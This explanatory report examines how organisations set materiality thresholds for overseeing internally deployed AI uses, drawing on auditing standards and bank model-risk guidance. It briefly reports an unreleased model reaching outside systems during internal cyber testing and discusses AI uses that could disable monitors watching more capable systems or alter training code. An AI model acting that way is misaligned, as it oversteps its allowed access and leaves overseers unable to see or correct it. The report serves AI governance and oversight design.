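# Setting materiality thresholds for oversight of internally deployed AI systems

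## What has to be decided, and what materiality means

AI developers, banks, government agencies and other organisations run many AI systems that no outside customer sees. Some take notes in meetings, while others write software, search confidential records, or run experiments with their safeguards switched off. An organisation with a few hundred such uses and a handful of qualified reviewers cannot give every use the most demanding oversight, so it has to decide which ones get it. A materiality threshold is the score or condition at which a use moves from light to heavy oversight.

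US federal agencies face this problem in public because they must report their AI uses to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They listed 3,611 for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). NASA had 425, and the departments of Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice had more than 300 each, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies labelled 12% of the total "high-impact", which obliges them to follow minimum risk-management practices or stop the use. Similarly, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that surveyed firms rated 16% of their AI uses high in materiality, 22% medium and 62% low. In both countries the organisations graded their own uses, so these shares don't establish whether the grades are right. Among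 the British firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the technology.

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators cannot independently determine which systems the companies building the most capable models run internally, what those systems can do, or what they are used for.

### The terms

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use only inside the organisation that developed or runs it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

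Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, use a different definition. They count a model as internally deployed whenever it does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. They argue that a definition restricted to in-house models would leave out much safety-critical work. Their concern is reasonable, because a public model connected to an AI company's private code becomes part of a system that no customer can use, and it can do as much damage there as a secret model could. Grading each use of a model, instead of the model itself, removes most of the difficulty of choosing between the two definitions.

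A use is a particular model, with particular access, doing a particular job for particular people. A chatbot that drafts job adverts for a personnel department is one use. If the same chatbot also reads salary records and advises managers on pay, that is another use and needs its own grade.

Research-only use means running a model for training, testing or experiments rather than for the organisation's ordinary work. For example, a team might measure how well an unreleased model finds software flaws in a sealed test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model in the research stage trains without live internet access, and after a safety review employees can use it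 with access to the internet and company systems. Despite the initial restriction, the research stage may not be safer than internal deployment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that models in development may not have finished their safety training, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that one unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing in 2026.

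Heavy oversight means review before the use starts, limits on access, close monitoring, a named owner, and independent checking. An agent that can change the code for training the next model is an obvious candidate. Light oversight means adding the use to the list of uses, keeping basic logs, and watching for changes that would raise its grade. This is about right for a tool that summarizes meeting transcripts.

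Something is material if it is important enough to change a decision, which here is whether to apply heavy oversight. Permission to rewrite training code is material because a reviewer who learned of it would no longer be content with basic logging. Auditors apply the same idea to errors in company accounts, and bank supervisors apply it to the models that banks rely on. The Bank of England asked firms to rate each use of a model by its impact. Firms could consider size, such as the money exposed or the number of customers affected, and purpose, including how much the model informs business decisions and how it could affect the firm's solvency. An AI developer can borrow only part of this, because the importance of a coding agent inside a laboratory lies in what it can reach and change. The agent has no customers and no book value, so it would score close to zero on size alone.

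Proportionality means that the strictness of oversight should match the size of the risk. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) applies this principle to AI uses that rely on off-the-shelf commercial products. OMB judged it impracticable to require a separate report on every such use, but agencies still had to certify each year that these uses exist and report any high-impact use individually.

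### How internal use differs from public release

Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave internal deployment its first long treatment in April 2025. They acknowledged that much of it was conjecture, since there was no public evidence of what access companies gave to the models they ran in-house. They reasoned largely from incentives. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so one could expect pressure inside a company to weaken them. A company also has less reason to invest in making a system reliable when neither its reputation nor its sales depend on that system.

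By January 2026, Kwon and Casper could describe more of the differences between internal and public deployment. Public models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests and have content filters. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because unrestricted models are more useful to them. Customers reach the model through a metered and logged interface that allows only a few things, while an employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message), connect new tools, or have several AI systems call on one another with little human attention. The internal system itself may be able to read private code, change experimental code, and launch training runs.

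Internally deployed AI systems are also doing bigger jobs. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that the company's model Claude plays a very active role in designing the next Claude. An error in that work can pass into a model that the public later uses.

Problems with an internal system are also less likely to be noticed, because it lacks the scrutiny that customers, researchers, journalists and competitors give a public model. The one partial exception came in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and a company could withdraw without anyone outside learning of it. METR also assessed risk for each company rather than for each use.

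Staff can notice faults for themselves if they monitor how a model is used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited and monitored internal use of one model, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed and paused access. If OpenAI had graded the use as minor and kept only basic logs, it might well have learned of the failures later, or from somebody else.

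None of this makes every internal use riskier. An employer knows its staff and controls their working environment, which is how Kwon and Casper explain why companies are willing to accept weaker safeguards. A meeting summariser is a modest tool whether or not it is sold to customers. The loss of outside observers matters mostly because a wrong grade can cause harm for longer.

### The model, the use and the safeguards

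People who disagree about whether a system needs heavy oversight are often answering different questions: how dangerous the model is, how much this use of it matters, or how good the safeguards are. Charnock and colleagues' proposal for what developers should disclose has separate headings for these (capabilities, usage and safety mitigations), plus a fourth for governance.

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, for instance whether it can break into well-defended computer systems. Developers estimate this with capability tests, and the result applies whatever job the model is given. The importance of a use depends on what the system can access, how long it runs before a person checks on it, and what happens if it makes a mistake. Stix and colleagues sort internal uses by how much people delegate to the system, from light professional help, through work support, to a "virtual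 worker" that makes decisions on its own.

The quality of safeguards depends on monitors, access limits and human review, and an organisation's estimate of it can change even when the model and its use do not. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This gave Anthropic reason to trust its safeguards less, although its models had become no more dangerous and their jobs no more important.

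An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a company uses one capable model in two ways. In the first, the model writes one-page summaries of meeting transcripts and has access to nothing else. In the second, it reviews changes to the code that will train its successor and merges the changes it approves. The model is equally dangerous in both uses. The summaries matter little, because people who attended the meeting can spot a bad one, whereas a flaw in the training code could affect every later model. Suppose also that the company barely logs the summariser, but has an automated monitor on the merging agent and an engineer who checks every merge.

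A company that considered only the model would give both uses the same grade. Considering only the safeguards could be worse, because the company might conclude that the merging agent is well controlled, move it to light oversight, and so remove the monitor and the engineer that its conclusion depended on. A company therefore has to judge how important a use is before giving credit for safeguards.

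Weak models can also be used for important tasks. Stix and colleagues left small, specialised systems out of their study because most are unlikely to pose severe risks, but they noted a few exceptions, including models that monitor other models. Such a monitor may be unable to do much harm by its own actions, but if it fails, the people relying on it can no longer see what a more dangerous system is doing.

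Sometimes a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards however it is used. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, regardless of the company's deployment plans. A rule like this sets minimum safeguards for every use of the model, but it doesn't help decide which uses need more.

### Grading too low and grading too high

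An organisation can under-grade by giving light oversight to a use that matters, or over-grade by giving heavy oversight to a use that does not.

Agencies may have under-graded some uses in the federal inventory. FedScoop reported that agencies had listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but had themselves assessed them as not high-impact. Many of these agencies argued that the AI output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventory, called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said that it can be hard to tell what the principal basis of a decision is, and much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process. Some agencies also removed the high-impact label from uses around the time such uses had to meet the minimum practices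 or stop. The timing does not prove any of the grades wrong, since an approaching deadline is also a reason to look at a use more carefully. But the people who assign the grades have an incentive to choose a low one, because it saves them work.

Over-grading wastes scarce effort. OpenAI has said that its stronger evidence requirements slow model releases, according to EconoTimes, and eWeek reported that in August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards. Such delays may be well worth accepting for a frontier model, but even a small fraction of them would be hard to defend for a meeting summariser. Over-grading also spreads reviewers too thinly. If a team can properly examine 40 uses a year and the threshold requires it to review 120, each use gets a third of the attention it needs. Enough over-grading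 therefore leaves the few uses that could do serious harm with too little scrutiny, as under-grading does.

Over-grading is also easier to notice than under-grading, because staff complain about pointless reviews. An under-graded use leaves thin logs and has no independent checker, so the first sign of the mistake may be an incident. An organisation that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to drift towards lighter grades, unless it also checks the uses it graded low for mistakes.

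The procedure for reaching and keeping a sound decision has six steps:

1. List the uses, minor ones included, and find out what the law already requires for each.
2. Score each use for the harm it could do.
3. Set the threshold, along with any overriding conditions, meaning facts about a use that require heavy oversight whatever its total score.
4. Match the oversight to the result.
5. Grade a use again when its model, access, job or users change.
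6. Have people who did not assign the grades check them, and test a sample of the uses below the threshold.

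## How auditors set materiality and how their judgments fail

Auditors faced this problem long before AI developers did. They check a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. A large company records far more transactions than anyone could check, so an auditor decides how large an error must be to matter and plans the work around that amount. Courts have defined materiality, professional standards set out a procedure for applying it, and researchers have studied some of the thresholds auditors used. This provides some evidence of how well a materiality threshold works when the people applying it have reasons to keep it loose.

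### The legal test

The US legal test for materiality comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder and his family, and five National nominees joined TSC's board of ten. The board, with those nominees abstaining, proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement had left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

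The appeals court sided with Northway and counted as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of a lawsuit could bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information" that would not help them decide. The justices held instead that there must be "a substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered the missing fact important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder does not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would probably have carried real weight or, in the words accountants still quote, significantly altered the "total mix" of information.

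Under the "total mix" test, whether a fact is material depends on what the reader already knows, as the omitted chairmanship shows. The statement had told shareholders about the 34% stake and the five nominees, so the justices would not rule that the chairmanship was obviously important as well. They added that if the statement had left out the stake and the nominees, it would have been indisputably misleading.

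The case also shows how much the size of an omission depends on what it is compared with. National's offer included warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. They were trading at $5.25, but the statement did not mention that an investment bank that had judged the offer fair valued them at about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium for holders of TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen on news of the deal. The premium was still 14% when measured against prices from early October, when they had set the terms. The Supreme Court left that dispute for a trial, because materiality calls for "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer.

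Materiality depends on what matters to shareholders, but auditors have to judge this without shareholders there to ask. *Comparing Auditors' and Users' Materiality Judgments*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls predicting what other people will consider important an "unenviable task."

### Three amounts and a buffer

Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 320 covers how to set materiality when planning an audit, and ISA 450 covers how to evaluate errors found during the audit. National bodies issue their own editions. The current British edition is *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) issued *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 320* (2026) for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

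In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), now numbered AS 2105, sets rules for planning and adopts the Supreme Court's test. Its *AS 2810* sets rules for evaluating errors.

Take a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $40 million. Its auditor might set three amounts:

| Level | Calculation | Amount | Where the percentage comes from |
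|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of $40 million | $2 million | An example in ISA 320 |
| Performance materiality | 75% of $2 million | $1.5 million | Firms' habit |
| Clearly trivial | 5% of $2 million | $100,000 | Firms' habit |

Overall materiality is the size at which errors, alone or together, would make the accounts as a whole misleading. ISA 320 gives two examples of percentages an auditor may find appropriate: 5% of profit for a profit-making manufacturer, and 1% of revenue or spending for a not-for-profit organisation. Auditors may use higher or lower percentages, or a different benchmark, such as revenue, if profit swings a lot from year to year. AS 2105 requires a specific amount but gives no percentage.

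Performance materiality is the lower amount that auditors use to design their tests. They set it below overall materiality because small errors add up and tests can miss some of them. Suppose the manufacturer has overstated what its customers owe it by $1.6 million and the value of its stock by $500,000. Each error is below $2 million, but their $2.1 million total is material. Tests designed to detect errors of $2 million could miss both, while tests designed to detect errors of $1.5 million should catch the larger one. Two errors of $1.1 million each could still go undetected. Using the lower amount reduces the risk of missing a material total but doesn't eliminate it, and ISA 320 only requires the auditor to reduce that risk to "an appropriately low level".

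The right size for the buffer depends on the company. US auditors, who call the lower amount "tolerable misstatement", must take account of the errors they found in earlier years, so a company with a poor record should get a larger buffer. If a company has several sites, the auditor sets the amount for each site below the overall figure, since errors at different sites add up. Auditors also set lower levels for items that readers especially care about, such as directors' pay or deals with the directors' own businesses. If the errors found so far come close to the overall figure, under PCAOB rules the auditor should do more testing or have the company correct its books, because undetected errors could easily push the total over that figure.

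The lowest of the three amounts is the cut-off for errors the auditor can ignore. Anything above it goes on a running list, even if it is far too small to matter alone. AS 2810 lets the auditor leave out only errors that are "clearly trivial", which is not the same as "not material". A clearly trivial error is inconsequential by any criterion of size, nature or circumstances, both alone and in combination with others. If there is any doubt, the auditor has to list the error. Twenty errors of just under $100,000 would come to almost $2 million, so an auditor who expects many small errors should choose a lower cut-off. A $50,000 bribe would go on the list whatever the cut-off, because of its nature.

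Finally, auditors must record the amounts they chose, the factors they considered and any later changes, which lets an inspector or researcher find out what the threshold was.

### Why a percentage is not enough

By the late 1990s some companies were treating the 5% convention as an allowance for errors. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, complained in a speech that companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling. When someone challenged them, they answered, "It doesn't matter. It's immaterial," according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

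The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). The staff considered a company whose errors together overstated net income by 4%, and concluded that the company and its auditor could not assume the errors were immaterial just because they fell under 5%. The staff did not object to using a percentage as a first step, but said that relying on it exclusively had "no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin is the staff's interpretation and does not have the force of an SEC rule, but it remains in everyday use. Grant Thornton's *Evaluating and correcting financial statement errors* lists it among the guidance that companies should apply.

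The staff gave examples of small errors that may well be material. They include an error that:

- turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss
- masks a change in earnings or some other trend
- hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts
- affects whether the company is complying with regulations, a loan agreement or another contract
- increases managers' pay, for example by earning them a bonus
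- conceals an unlawful transaction
- concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important to its future
- involves something that the company could have measured exactly and did not need to estimate.

Suppose the $40 million manufacturer loses $300,000 in an exceptionally bad year, but a $500,000 error in its books makes it report a $200,000 profit. ISA 320 lets an auditor base materiality on normal profits when one year is exceptional, so overall materiality might still be $2 million, four times the error. Yet most investors would want to know that the company had lost money.

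Several items on the list, including loan agreements, bonus targets and analysts' forecasts, involve thresholds at which somebody will act. A small error can push the company across one of them, so in these cases the size of the error is a poor guide to the size of its consequences. Concealing an unlawful transaction matters instead as evidence about the people running the company.

The staff applied similar reasoning to deliberate errors. Managers who misstate a figure to "manage" reported earnings presumably believe that investors will care about the difference, and that belief is evidence that investors would. Intent alone does not make an error material. But US law also requires listed companies to keep accurate books in reasonable detail, so a deliberate error can be unlawful even if it is immaterial.

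A company also cannot use one error to cancel another. If it materially overstates its revenue and overstates its costs by the same amount, its profit is unchanged, but readers are still misled about how much it sells. The auditor has to consider each error separately, then all of them together, including any that build up over several years.

Both ISA 320 and the PCAOB's planning standard acknowledge that auditors cannot practically design tests to find every error that matters only because of its nature. For example, a test designed to find discrepancies of $1.5 million can easily miss a $50,000 bribe. So these qualitative factors mostly help auditors judge errors they have already found.

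### What auditors' thresholds look like

Auditors in the United States seldom publish their materiality thresholds, so researchers long had to infer them from the errors that companies later corrected. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) instead uses the actual thresholds, taken from documents that the eight largest audit firms had given to PCAOB inspectors. The documents cover 4,284 yearly audits of 2,150 companies between 2005 and 2015.

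The auditors' thresholds varied a good deal around 5% of profit. Differences in profit, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts. The weight on each measure shifted with the company's circumstances, such as how well it was performing.

This is partly reassuring, since it suggests that auditors choose a benchmark to suit the company, but it also means that size accounts for nearly all of the threshold. Critics have long suspected that auditors give too little weight to the qualitative factors in the SEC staff's list. The 90% figure is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because Choudhary and colleagues studied the amounts that auditors set at the planning stage. Auditors could still have considered an error's nature when they found one.

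More worryingly, auditors who set loose thresholds, near the top of the normal range for a company of that kind, spent fewer hours on the audit, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections to the accounts. In extreme cases, their clients were also more likely to have to restate their accounts later.

Auditors may set looser thresholds for companies with well-run finance departments, which also take less time to audit. This could explain the hours and the fees, but it does not easily explain the restatements, because well-run companies should have fewer of them. Still, the study shows associations and does not prove that a loose threshold causes bad accounts. The sample is also unusual, since the PCAOB picks audits for inspection partly because it expects to find problems in them. Choudhary and colleagues tested for this bias and found little sign that it drove their results, though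 they could not rule it out.

Auditors have much the same incentive as federal agencies that grade their own AI uses. A looser threshold saves them work now, while any harm appears later and falls mostly on others.

### Errors that companies correct quietly

When a US company finds a material error in accounts it has already published, it must restate them and promptly announce the fact. This is called a "Big R" restatement. If the error was not material to the old accounts, the company can often just revise the old figures the next time it reports, which is called a "little r" restatement. A Big R restatement is much more public because it requires a special filing with the SEC and a revision does not (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?*, 2019). Managers therefore have a strong reason to conclude that an error was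 immaterial.

Researchers from the universities of Arizona, Indiana and Duke examined 3,559 errors that managers had corrected as immaterial between October 2008 and December 2015. The Eller College of Management's *Immaterial Errors Point to Control Deficiencies* (2021) reports that the frequency of such corrections rose from 4% to more than 10% over the period, while that of material corrections fell from 3.2% to 1.5%.

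That could be good news if managers were catching small problems before they grew, as official guidance from the period encouraged them to do. But they may instead have been putting a milder label on errors they would once have called material. Counts of corrections cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they record the label managers chose.

*Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2021) reports that supposedly immaterial errors predicted further errors, both material and immaterial, as well as SEC letters querying the company's accounts and serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Investors did care about at least some of these errors, since share prices fell modestly but detectably when companies corrected them. Prices fell further if the correction reduced income or involved several issues.

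None of this shows that managers had mislabelled any particular error. A $200,000 mistake can be immaterial in itself and still be a sign of a badly run finance department, so small errors are worth recording and studying even when they were rightly treated as immaterial. The same probably applies to minor faults in AI uses under light oversight. An assistant that keeps opening files it does not need may have done no damage, but its behaviour suggests that somebody set its permissions carelessly.

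More direct evidence of bias comes from Paul Munter, who was then the SEC's acting chief accountant. In *Assessing Materiality*, Munter (2022) wrote that some of the analyses companies and auditors had brought to his staff "appear to be biased" towards finding that an error was not material. Little r restatements had risen from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Some people put this down mainly to better audits and financial controls, and the total number of restatements did fall every year from 2013 to 2020. Munter said only that his staff were watching the trend.

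Munter was firmer about the arguments companies made for dismissing their errors. Some claimed that investors ignored a particular line in the accounts, or old accounts in general, so errors there could not matter. Munter pointed out that this reasoning would excuse almost any error, however large. Others said that their competitors had made the same mistake, or that a second error had cancelled out the first.

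The SEC staff's 1999 bulletin had explained how qualitative factors could make a small error material, but companies were now citing such factors to argue that a big error was immaterial. Munter did not rule this out, but he thought it became harder to justify as the error grew. He also rejected the idea that an honest mistake is less likely to be material. Although a lie is evidence that the liar thought the figure mattered, an honest mistake is not evidence that the figure was unimportant.

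Munter named several reasons for bias, including lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, a lower share price and rules that can make executives hand back pay after a restatement. His statement is limited as evidence because it gives the views of his staff, has no legal force, and does not count how often they met each argument. The staff would also tend to see the difficult cases, because companies bring those to them. Still, the statement shows that people with a great deal to lose made these arguments to a regulator who had the power to reject them. The arguments are probably worse where no regulator reviews them.

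An outside inspector can help, but someone then has to judge the inspections. On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest audit firms. The reports on the Big Four, whose clients make up about 80% of the value of US listed companies, showed improvements that *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) called "astonishing". Either better audits or easier inspections would produce results like that.

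### The case for leaving it to judgment

Regulators haven't set a numerical threshold for materiality, even though judgment leaves so much room for bias. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, considered setting one and decided against it. According to an SEC staff bulletin, the FASB thought that only people with all the facts could judge materiality, and that no general standard could capture everything that goes into "an experienced human judgment".

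There are good reasons to leave materiality to auditors' judgment. A fixed threshold of 5% of profit makes no sense for a charity, or for a company whose profit is close to zero this year. It would also miss a smaller misstatement that turns a loss into a profit. And if the number were published, companies would know how much they could misstate without consequence. Levitt complained that companies were already keeping deliberate errors just under the ceiling. The finding that auditors adjust their benchmarks to suit each client also gives the profession some support, since it shows that they do more than multiply profit by 5%.

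In 2024, 25 years after the bulletin, experts told an SEC advisory committee that the guidance did not need changing. They included Lynn Turner, the former SEC chief accountant who had been its architect, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024). Munter, who had complained most publicly about how companies used the guidance, did not ask for a fixed number either. He wanted companies to set aside their own interests, and audit firms to have people with enough knowledge and authority review the difficult decisions.

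The weakness in the auditors' case is its assumption that the person exercising judgment wants to get the answer right. The FASB acknowledged a study that found little uniformity among auditors' decisions. If two competent auditors can defend quite different thresholds, an auditor who prefers the looser one can usually find a respectable reason for it. A rule is crude, but departures from it are easier to notice.

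On balance, the evidence favours using both a numerical threshold and judgment. The threshold is a good starting point, and people should be free to use judgment to make the treatment stricter. Making it more lenient should require a better reason and a review by someone with nothing to gain from the decision.

### What carries over to AI

Like an auditor, an organisation should leave a buffer by setting its threshold somewhat below the point at which it thinks a use becomes seriously dangerous, because its grades will sometimes be wrong and small uses add up. If thirty coding assistants each have access to one modest project and all run on the same model, a flaw in that model could affect every project at once, even though no single entry in the list of uses would look alarming. The PCAOB's rule for companies with several sites is relevant when each department grades its own uses, because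 somebody has to consider the total. An organisation that has found wrong grades in the past should leave a wider margin.

Qualitative conditions matter for AI oversight too. An AI use with two users and a tiny budget can still be able to switch off the monitor that watches a more powerful system. A reviewer would want to know that regardless of the score, just as an investor would want to know about a hidden loss. Munter's experience suggests that such conditions should only raise a grade. If staff may also use them to lower one, they will find reasons to, and the federal agencies' "principal basis" argument may be an early example.

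AI reviewers have one advantage over auditors. An auditor cannot search a million payments for the one that is a bribe, but an organisation can check whether each AI use on its list could change training code or disable a monitor. The results depend on how complete and accurate the list is.

Auditors' practice of writing down their reasons is also worth copying. The record should include the grade, the facts behind it and any later change, so that a checker can test the reasoning without starting from scratch. Records also reveal patterns across decisions. Under AS 2810, auditors look for bias when a company's estimates are each reasonable but all err in the same direction. A checker could do the same with AI grades. If the threshold is 20 points and a department has nine uses that score 18 or 19 and none that score 20 or 21, the checker should ask how the department arrived at those scores.

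The way auditing treats control weaknesses may fit AI better than any of these. When managers assess a weakness in their financial controls, they have to consider how large an error it could allow. Munter stressed that the actual error is only the starting point, and a company can have a serious weakness without having made a serious error. Similarly, the grade for an AI agent with access to training code should depend on what a failure could do, even if the agent has worked for six months without an incident.

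Other parts of the auditors' approach do not transfer to AI oversight. The legal test depends on a reasonable investor, who is outside the company and can sue it. The person who reads the grade for an AI use is usually a colleague of whoever assigned it, and the people a bad decision would hurt may never learn that the use existed. Companies can also correct their accounts afterwards, at least on paper, but no such correction is available to a company that has lost control of a dangerous model.

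The biggest difference between auditing and AI oversight is that auditors can measure errors in money. They can set a threshold at 5% of profit, add a $1.6 million error to a $500,000 one, and hold back a quarter of the threshold as a buffer. A leaked personnel file, a spoiled experiment and a hidden flaw in the next model have no common unit. An organisation can score each of them from 1 to 5, and will probably have to, but two harms that score 2 do not add up to one that scores 4, and there is no overall figure from which to hold back a quarter. Auditors disagree about materiality even with a common unit and decades of practice, so people who grade AI uses should expect to disagree more, and should not treat a difference of one or two points as a measurement.

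## How bank supervisors grade models and banks, and how the grading has failed

Bank supervisors have long had to grade risks that can be only partly measured in money. Under their guidance, banks grade their own models to decide how closely to check each one. Supervisors also grade the banks themselves to decide how strict the rules for each should be. Grading models is the closer parallel to grading uses of AI, but banks keep those grades private, so outsiders can seldom tell whether they are right. Grading whole banks leaves a public record, which includes the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

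### The US guidance on models

On April 17, 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on model risk. Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on a model's output. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaces its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

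The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) bases a model's materiality on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Models that help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier in purpose than other models. Either high exposure or an important purpose is enough to make a model material, so a model the bank uses to meet a legal duty can be material even if its exposure is low.

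The regulators treat a model's quality separately from its materiality, under "inherent risk", which rises with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and the weakness of its data. A bank then judges overall risk by considering inherent risk in the context of materiality, and the regulators give no formula for this.

Bank regulators use "inherent risk" more narrowly than people who grade AI, for whom it means the risk of a use before counting any safeguards. If a bank uses an elaborate model trained on patchy data to forecast how many phone calls it will get tomorrow, the inherent risk is high in the regulators' sense because the forecast could easily be wrong. It is low in the AI sense because a wrong forecast leaves some customers on hold for ten minutes. An organisation that copies a bank's scores into its own AI scheme without accounting for this difference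 could rate a low-risk use as high-risk, or the reverse.

A bank that decides a model is immaterial may still identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. The call forecast might become material if the bank began using it to set overnight staffing on the fraud line. Light oversight of AI means something close to this, and it takes very few resources.

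The regulators also want banks to consider their models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time. They warn that even a sound model can be high-risk if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. They also ask for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with the independence and standing to get a model changed.

A bank grades only the tools it counts as models, so anything it leaves out gets no grade, however much damage it could do. SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". The new definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it.

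The regulators also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a conventional statistical model that scores card payments for fraud, but not a chatbot or an agent that investigates the same payments. Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance omits.

Even where SR 26-2 applies, it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but also to smaller banks that have unusually many or complex models, or activities beyond ordinary community banking.

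This lighter approach is defensible, because SR 11-7 called for banks to review every model at least once a year, which is a lot of work for a model that forecasts phone calls. Under SR 26-2, the timing can depend on the model's purpose, how often it changes and other practical matters. But a bank that wants to save money can now give a model a low grade, review it rarely and face no criticism for ignoring the guidance.

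### What fills the gap for AI agents

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. No such request seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State supervisors published risk tiers for their examiners in September, as American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports. On November 4, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examining "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI, following a recent executive order.

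The OCC suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2's definition of a model excludes most rule-based software, so the riskier system might never get a grade.

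Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors that a bank could consider, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, what permissions the system has, and what else depends on it. Most of these would also suit an AI developer. The law firm notes that the framework sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks.

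One of the OCC's criteria, human oversight, is a safeguard. A bank that counts it when classifying a use could repeat the mistake in the merging-agent example, where good safeguards lead to a grade that removes them. Singapore's regulator proposed a way to avoid this problem.

### Singapore, Britain and Canada

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began consulting on AI guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on October 7, 2026. The guidelines apply to every financial institution in the country, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Unlike the US guidance, they cover generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

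In the draft, MAS proposed that institutions judge the materiality of each AI use on three factors:

- impact, meaning what a failure could do to the institution, its customers and others
- complexity, including how new the technology is and how hard its output is to explain
- reliance, meaning how much the institution lets the AI do without a person, and whether it has an alternative if the AI fails.

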